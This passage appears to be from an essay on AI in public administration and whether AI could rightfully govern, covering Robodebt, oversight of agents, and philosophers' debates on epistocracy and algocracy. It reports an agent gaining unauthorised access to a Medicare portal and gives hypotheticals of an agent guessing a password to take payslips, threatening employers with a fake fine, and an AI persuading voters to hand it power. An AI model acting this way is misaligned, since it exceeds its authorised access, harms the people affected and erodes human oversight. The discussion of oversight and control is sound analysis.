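Green notes that appeals put the burden on people who may already have suffered harm and may not know how to challenge a decision. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system is accurate. Robodebt also showed that a successful appeal may help only the person who brought it. The agency should have to check whether the same mistake affected others, and the tribunal should publish rulings that matter beyond a single case.

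#### Staged authority

An agency can also give a system more power gradually, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. A benefits agency might first let an AI recommend decisions, then approve straightforward claims by itself. The agency could let it refuse claims later and raise debts last, because a wrong refusal can leave a family without money for food. A wrong approval mainly costs the government money, at least until it tries to recover the payment.

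The agency should decide beforehand what would lead it to reduce the AI's powers again. For example, officials might resume approving refusals if more than 2% of sampled refusals were wrong. Caputo would also require the agency to go through a new legal process when an update to an AI model effectively changes the rule it applies.

These methods mostly find mistakes after the fact, so they suit decisions that an agency can reverse. There is still a good case for having someone check each decision before an operation or the removal of a child from a family, even if the reviewer catches few errors. The agency should test whether that review does more good than harm.

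Better procedures also cannot remove the political pressure behind a scheme like Robodebt. Terry Carney, who ruled against income averaging as a tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such disasters.

### Overseeing what an agent does

Robodebt's software could do harm only by producing false debts. General AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as web browsers and email, and can do harm during those steps even if the final answer is correct. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The same year, according to press reports, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its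 authorised scope.

Checking answers might not reveal this kind of problem. Suppose a benefits agency asks an AI agent to find out whether a claimant reported her income correctly. The agent cannot get her payslips, so it guesses a password and takes them from her employer's computer. It correctly concludes that she owes A$800. The case would pass an outcome audit, and she might have no reason to appeal.

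The agency would therefore need to oversee the agent's conduct as well. It could restrict which systems the agent can enter, cut off its access if it tries to enter others, and keep a log that the agent cannot alter. A stop button alone would be a weak safeguard, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone presses it.

An AI agent's conduct is in one respect easier to oversee than its answers. Simple software can check whether an agent has tried to enter a forbidden system, even if the agent is far better than any official at assessing benefits. The software can also check every attempt instead of a sample. Misuse of permitted access is harder to detect. An agent allowed to email employers could threaten one with a made-up fine, and it could send more messages in an hour than an official could read in a week. The agency might have to limit the agent to sending a few approved letters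 and have a person write any others.

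## Whether better decisions would give an AI the right to govern

Audits, appeals and access limits exist because systems make mistakes or exceed their instructions. Even an AI that did neither, and chose laws and policies better than any person or parliament could, might not have a right to rule. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether such skill gives someone that right. Epistocracy is rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly, and until recently the only candidates were human. Algocracy is government in which algorithms make or structure the binding decisions.

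### The case for AI rule

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the argument for epistocracy in three steps. Some political decisions are better than others, regardless of the procedure used to make them. Some people are better than others at finding the better decisions. If good outcomes are what make government legitimate, these people should hold most or all of the power. An AI that made better decisions than anyone would fit the second step more easily than any group of people does.

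Better decisions by an AI could save many lives, which makes the argument for letting it govern hard to dismiss. A parliament that picks the worse of two health policies may cause thousands of deaths, and most of those who die will have had no real say in the choice. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything in digital form and knows what citizens want, but decides by its own judgement of justice and the common good. He argues that people who value democracy only for its results would have to accept a moral obligation to hand power to such a system once it was reliable and secure.

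Many objections to epistocracy are really objections to the experts. Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange between the philosopher David Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan, argues that even if graduates know more economics than other voters, they may share some trait that narrows their moral views. Researchers can control for race, class, gender and religion, but a reasonable citizen could still suspect that they had missed another such trait.

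Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, do not apply to AI. Objections about bias might not apply because researchers could test an AI on 10,000 pairs of cases that differ only in the claimant's race or party, more than any human ruler would agree to judge. The AI also might not need credentials if it had publicly forecast the effects of hundreds of laws and anyone could compare the forecasts with what happened.

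Lechterman suggests that rule by an AI might undermine equality less than rule by a human elite, which implies that everyone else is less wise or matters less. An AI ruler would not live among its subjects or enjoy privileges, so obeying it might be less humiliating than obeying a better-educated neighbour.

Ministers who accept the same forecast can still disagree about a policy's aims, so an AI could make better decisions in every respect only if there were right answers about aims too, and it found them. This is a large assumption, but philosophers who oppose AI rule often grant it, because they think that better decisions still would not give an AI the right to govern.

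### Why a patient can refuse and a citizen cannot

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that it is a fallacy to assume that expertise gives someone the right to govern. He calls this the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to it: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He starts with an old comparison between politics and medicine, which questions voting on wars and budgets because nobody would put a life-or-death medical decision to a vote. Estlund answers that a doctor's right to treat somebody comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. If a patient understands the risk and refuses an operation, the surgeon may not operate, even if he is certain it would save her life. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some basis other than consent or expertise.

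Consent also makes a practical difference. A patient who distrusts a medical AI can ask for a doctor or go without treatment, and other patients can keep using it. But a citizen who distrusts an AI's tax law still owes the tax. Few people can easily emigrate, and those who did would owe taxes to another government. Patients can therefore adopt a medical AI one at a time, while a ruling AI would need authority from the start, even over people who had refused it.

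Medicine is also sometimes compulsory, as when someone with a dangerous infection has to isolate. But the power to require this comes from a public health law, and the doctor cannot lengthen the isolation just because she is very good at diagnosis.

Estlund requires a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, which excludes the views of vicious people, for example. He does not require every citizen's consent, since no government could meet that standard. Even if one church were right about God's will, it still could not legitimately rule over atheists, because they can reasonably doubt that it is right.

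He also thinks that democracy must do better than chance to be legitimate, as well as being fair. Tossing a coin would be just as fair, since nobody would have any influence over the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when the jury was wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer and reasonable people can see that they do. A private detective who was right more often than juries would still have no authority to lock anyone up.

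#### Objections to Estlund

In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan argues that majorities boss people around too, and that a panel of economists that stops voters from imposing a tariff mostly protects consumers from the majority. Estlund answers in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some bosses are legitimate, but that "because I know best" is never a sufficient reason. Caplan replies (Cato Unbound, 2006) that this reason sounds much better than "because there are more of us".

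Mulligan objects that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. Estlund's partial answer is that majority rule does not require anyone to accept that somebody else is wiser. This removes one reason to reject democracy, but reasonable people could have others.

Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes a different argument, made by the philosopher Jason Brennan. Brennan agrees that expertise alone does not entitle anyone to power, but he argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not have power over others. Even if he is right, it would not follow that the most competent candidate should rule. Taking away a dangerous driver's licence does not give the best driver the right to drive everyone's car. Competence normally means being good enough, and a parliament could be good enough even if an AI would make better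 decisions.

AI is a harder case for Estlund than economists are, because his objection depends on reasonable doubt about who knows best. If an AI had publicly outperformed governments for 30 years, doubting its ability might no longer be reasonable. Estlund also argues that a government can have authority over people who never consented, if refusing consent would have been morally wrong. A supporter of AI rule could argue that refusing the AI would be wrong because other people would die of bad policy. An AI might therefore become legitimate on Estlund's own theory.

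The best reply is probably that a good record would settle doubts about the AI's forecasts but not about its aims. A Catholic and an atheist could agree that it perfectly predicts the effects of legalising assisted dying and still reasonably disagree about whether it chose the right law.

Citizens would also have to know which AI to obey. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues that following an expert helps people only if it is easier than working out the answer for themselves, and that in a diverse society different citizens have reason to trust different experts. Today's leading models can give nearly opposite advice about when to break a contract, and a citizen who cannot answer that question will struggle to tell which model is right. This problem would matter less if one AI were clearly better than all the others.

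#### Better decisions with worse results

*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, finds that Estlund's argument does not block every form of epistocracy. It suggests another reason expertise might not justify more authority: the available options may depend on who is choosing. Suppose an AI designs a road safety law that would save 100 lives a year if everybody obeyed it, and parliament's version would save 80. If 60% of drivers obey the AI's law and 90% obey parliament's, and the benefit is proportional to compliance, the AI's law saves 60 lives and parliament's saves 72.

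The AI could foresee the resistance and propose a milder law. But if people resist because an AI made the law, they may resist the milder one too. This argument is only about results, so it would no longer hold if people came to obey the AI as readily as they obey parliament.

### Reasons that nobody can follow

Danaher's own objection is that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and he argues that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is space, so a kettle may sit between a novel and a drill. The system is efficient and the workers know its purpose, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. Public agencies could gradually reach the same point by adopting one useful system after another, without any machine seizing power.

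Danaher thinks citizens need more than knowledge of a system's purpose. If the tax office selects a woman for an audit, she should be able to examine and dispute the factors that led to her selection, even if she does not see every detail. He expects this to be difficult, because companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that its own programmers may not understand, and many programs interact. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises a related argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar, that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them.

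Even so, Danaher doubts that governments should get rid of such systems. Algorithms could help an understaffed tax office catch more evaders, and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He wants to weigh those benefits against the loss of understanding, so they could outweigh his objection if the AI's decisions were good enough.

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) thinks that Danaher's argument is too simple. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate the public's rights or deny the public what it is owed. An official who conceals why he refused a permit wrongs the applicant because he has a duty to give her reasons. Algorithms do not seem to have duties of this kind, so Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. He concludes that opponents of AI rule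 need new arguments, but does not conclude that AI rule would be legitimate.

The first half of this argument is persuasive. Jurors in many countries deliberate in secret and give no reasons, and voters never have to explain their choices. Few people think either practice is illegitimate, partly because trial evidence is public and there are appeals and further elections.

The second half understates governments' responsibility. An AI may have no duties to citizens, but the people who install it and carry out its orders do. If an AI decides that a family should lose its benefits and a ministry stops the payments, the ministry owes the family an explanation. Nobody would have excused Robodebt on the grounds that a formula has no duties. Even if a system enforced its own decisions without any people, those who chose to build it would still have duties to the citizens it governed.

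### What a people would lose

Even if an AI explained its decisions perfectly, citizens would still have little to decide. To examine what they would be giving up, Lechterman asks what makes democracy valuable. If the answer is good results, a sufficiently good AI would make democracy obsolete. If it is social equality, he suspects that an AI ruler might preserve that too, because it is not a person with a higher status than others.

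This concedes too much. If one company or ministry owned the algocrat's computers, approved its updates and could switch it off, its staff would have far more power than everybody else. If nobody had that control, there would be no such elite, but nobody could correct the system either.

A third answer is self-determination. Citizens of a democracy can regard its laws as partly their own work, and Lechterman says that under AI rule they might feel alienated even from laws that served their interests. He is unsure how much this matters, and thinks many people might accept it in return for a large reduction in injustice. Each citizen of a democracy may also have little say in its laws now. In an electorate of 50 million, a single vote almost never changes the result, and those who voted for the losing side live under laws they opposed.

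Donahue avoids this difficulty by looking at the people as a whole. He argues that no form of epistocracy, including AI rule, gives a people enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, the citizens of a country that abolished slavery after decades of petitions, speeches and votes can claim abolition as something they did together and might have failed to do. If an AI had imposed the same law, the enslaved would have been just as free, but everyone else would only have obeyed. Unlike the worries about bias, this objection applies fully even to an AI that never makes a mistake.

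But preserving this opportunity can harm people. If an AI would have ended slavery 30 years earlier, it would be monstrous to tell enslaved people to wait so that the nation could earn its achievement. The objection seems much stronger for decisions where delay does little harm, such as how to commemorate a war. It requires only that citizens have adequate opportunity, not that they control everything, so it may support reserving many important questions for them while an AI handles others. People can also achieve things together outside government, through charities or science, though they cannot make a country's laws that way.

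### Rulers far more able than the ruled

Most of these arguments come from theories about people governing other people. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that such theories have always assumed rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. For example, legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers, but with help from staff economists they can tell whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and eventually appoint another. Rost asks what would happen if the gap were too wide for this kind of oversight.

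Rost examines a superintelligence with one defined job, such as checking compliance with a treaty, rather than an AI dictator. Human governments keep all their other powers, can override or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes that the system genuinely tries to do its job. He then applies six tests, trying each one first on a human institution or on software that people use.

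| Test | What it asks | Existing comparison | Rost's result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Software that predicts reoffending | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can somebody demand answers and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators with six-month terms | Depends on technical progress |
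| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

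The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. For example, a servant with a kind master is unfree because the master could still choose to interfere. When an official has too much power, a country can replace the official or limit the office. Rost argues that these remedies do not work when an AI's power comes from being more capable than people.

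The subsidiarity problem is that the AI's powers could expand gradually. If it polices one treaty very well, legislators will want it to police a second, and a crisis may persuade them to hand over much more. They might approve every step democratically and still end up with very little left to decide. Independent courts could enforce limits on the AI's mandate, and several AIs could check one another so that a single failure would not bring down the whole arrangement.

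Rost's most useful observation is that the safeguards would tend to fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to a legislature. But citizens who cannot understand a superintelligence will have trouble judging its reasons and performance and contesting its decisions. Suppose three safeguards each miss 20% of abuses. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same abuse only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20% if they always fail together.

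The tests come from democratic and republican theory, so it may be no surprise that an unelected superintelligence fails them. Rost replies that he has not rigged the tests, because existing institutions get mixed results on them. Those results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they suit an AI. Someone who cares only about results would reject several of the tests. Rost answers that person better, arguing that judging results requires an independent measure, and that an AI that understood the measures better than anyone could influence them.

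He is less convincing when he expects an AI's reasoning to be incomprehensible. He distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human mind could follow, and argues that an AI limited to ideas people can follow would lose its advantage. But an answer that is hard to find can be easy to check. A club chess player can follow a winning combination that only a program would have found. An AI might likewise compare a million tax systems and recommend one for reasons that fit on a page. Where no one could follow the reasons, the law could leave the decision to people, even though the result would be somewhat worse.

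### Advice, delegation and personal delegates

A government could use much of an AI's ability without making it sovereign by taking only advice from it, as American judges do with software that predicts reoffending. Rost notes that in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed one such program, COMPAS, to inform sentences but not determine them, and required warnings about its limits. This works as long as the judge can form an independent view. A parliament that accepted every recommendation because it could not evaluate any of them could still refuse one, but might never know when it should.

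Advice is also safer than automation because it leaves officials able to refuse an order. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and resist orders from within. A president who wanted to cancel his opponents' pensions would need clerks to do it, and some would refuse or leak the plan, while software might do it in a second. Officials' objections can fail, as Robodebt showed, but an automated agency might not raise any. The danger here comes from whoever commands the AI, and a more capable AI would make it worse.

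#### Delegation under administrative law

Legislatures already delegate decisions to agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from the American law on such agencies. The paper is about using AI to regulate AI, but the same controls could apply elsewhere. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must say so explicitly if it wants to delegate a question of major importance. The agency must notify the public of proposed rules, consider comments, and give the reasons it actually had when it made a decision. Courts can check whether these requirements were met without knowing whether the decision was the best one.

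Parliament might, for instance, let an AI set fishing quotas, with instructions to keep cod stocks above a certain level. The AI would publish each proposed quota with its reasons and answer objections from fishing crews, who might report that the cod have moved north. A court could cancel a quota if the AI had ignored the crews' evidence. The minister could suspend the system, and its mandate would expire after three years unless parliament renewed it.

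This arrangement answers Estlund's question, because the AI's authority would come from parliament, which could take it back. Its weak point is the requirement to give true reasons, because the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision, as Posner said of AI judges. Until researchers can check this, courts would be reviewing the AI's own explanation of its decision. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to inspect a model's reasoning more directly than anyone can inspect an official's, which would turn the weakness into an advantage.

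#### An AI for every citizen

Each citizen could have their own AI, instead of one AI for the whole country. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed personal bots that learn their owners' political views and negotiate laws with one another, replacing some or all politicians. Free Systems describes more modest delegates that would watch school board meetings, claim benefits their owners had overlooked, submit comments on proposed rules and suggest how to vote.

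Modest AI delegates could help people who have no time for politics, but they are not yet reliable representatives. Free Systems describes experiments in which AI agents changed their stated values after repetitive work, and more of them began to voice Marxist grievances. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website more easily than the major newspapers. Companies also control the models, so a citizen who told her delegate to lodge a complaint against its maker could not be sure that it would pursue the complaint fully.

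Lechterman finds a further problem in both Hidalgo's proposal and "data democracy", the writer Jamie Susskind's idea that governments could learn what people want from their purchases, travel and online activity. Such data may show what people do better than what they think the law should encourage. Even accurate data would leave out public debate, in which people sometimes change their minds. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* adds that democracy involves deciding together and being accountable for the decision. If 50 million bots agreed on a law overnight, citizens would have to obey it even if none of them had argued for it or read it, and replacing their bots the next morning would not change that.

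A country could also elect an AI, which would at least give it the same claim to office as a human politician. A chatbot called Alisa ran against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built one called SAM for a similar purpose. Lechterman notes that no such candidate has won. He doubts that a chatbot could do the job unsupervised, since politicians also negotiate, manage staff and sit on committees, though a more advanced AI might be able to.

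### What public support would show

If most citizens wanted an AI to govern, their support might seem to give it the consent it would otherwise lack. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed people in several countries about replacing at least some politicians with AI. Lechterman reports that 51% of Europeans supported the idea, as did more than 75% of respondents in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in the United Kingdom.

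The European result is too close to 50% to confidently call a majority. Even with 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. "At least some politicians" is also a mild proposal, since it could mean giving an AI ten seats in a parliament of 500. People who dislike their current politicians might agree to that without wanting an AI to rule them. The survey was done before ChatGPT, when few respondents had ever had a long conversation with an AI. Free Systems now describes a large majority of Americans as concerned about AI.

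Public acceptance matters whatever philosophers conclude about the right to rule. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief that those in power hold it rightfully. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, much as social media companies gave people new ways to speak but still met anger over who had put them in charge of public speech. He recommends making AI's rules in institutions that people already recognise, explaining them in familiar terms, and giving people a real chance to challenge decisions. These measures would make AI government more acceptable, but they wouldn't establish a right to govern, because a widespread belief can be mistaken, as belief in the divine right of kings was.

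The belief would be even weaker evidence if the AI had helped to create it. Experiments have shown that conversations with an AI can shift people's political opinions. Suppose 45% of voters favoured AI rule before a referendum, and the AI's campaign won over a tenth of the rest. Support would rise to 50.5%, and the AI would have won power through its skill at campaigning.

Persuading voters to change their constitution might be much harder than shifting opinions in an experiment. Persuasion can also be legitimate. If the AI won people over with accurate evidence, their consent would be better informed than before. But they might be unable to tell whether it had persuaded them with evidence or with the phrases that worked best on each of them.

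Medicine has faced a milder version of this problem, because doctors usually know more than the patients whose consent they seek. Doctors have to disclose the risks and alternatives, and patients can take time to decide and can later change their minds. A referendum could include some similar protections. The law could bar the AI from campaigning, give both sides equally capable AI assistance, and require a second vote a year later. But individual citizens still could not opt out, so the AI would also govern people who voted no and children too young to vote.

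The country as a whole could still change its mind if the AI's mandate had an end date and the AI gave up power on that date. But people would also need to remain capable of governing. After 20 years of excellent AI rule, there might be few experienced legislators or senior officials left, and voters might have stopped following politics. People could then have good reason to fear taking power back, even if they had the legal right to do so.
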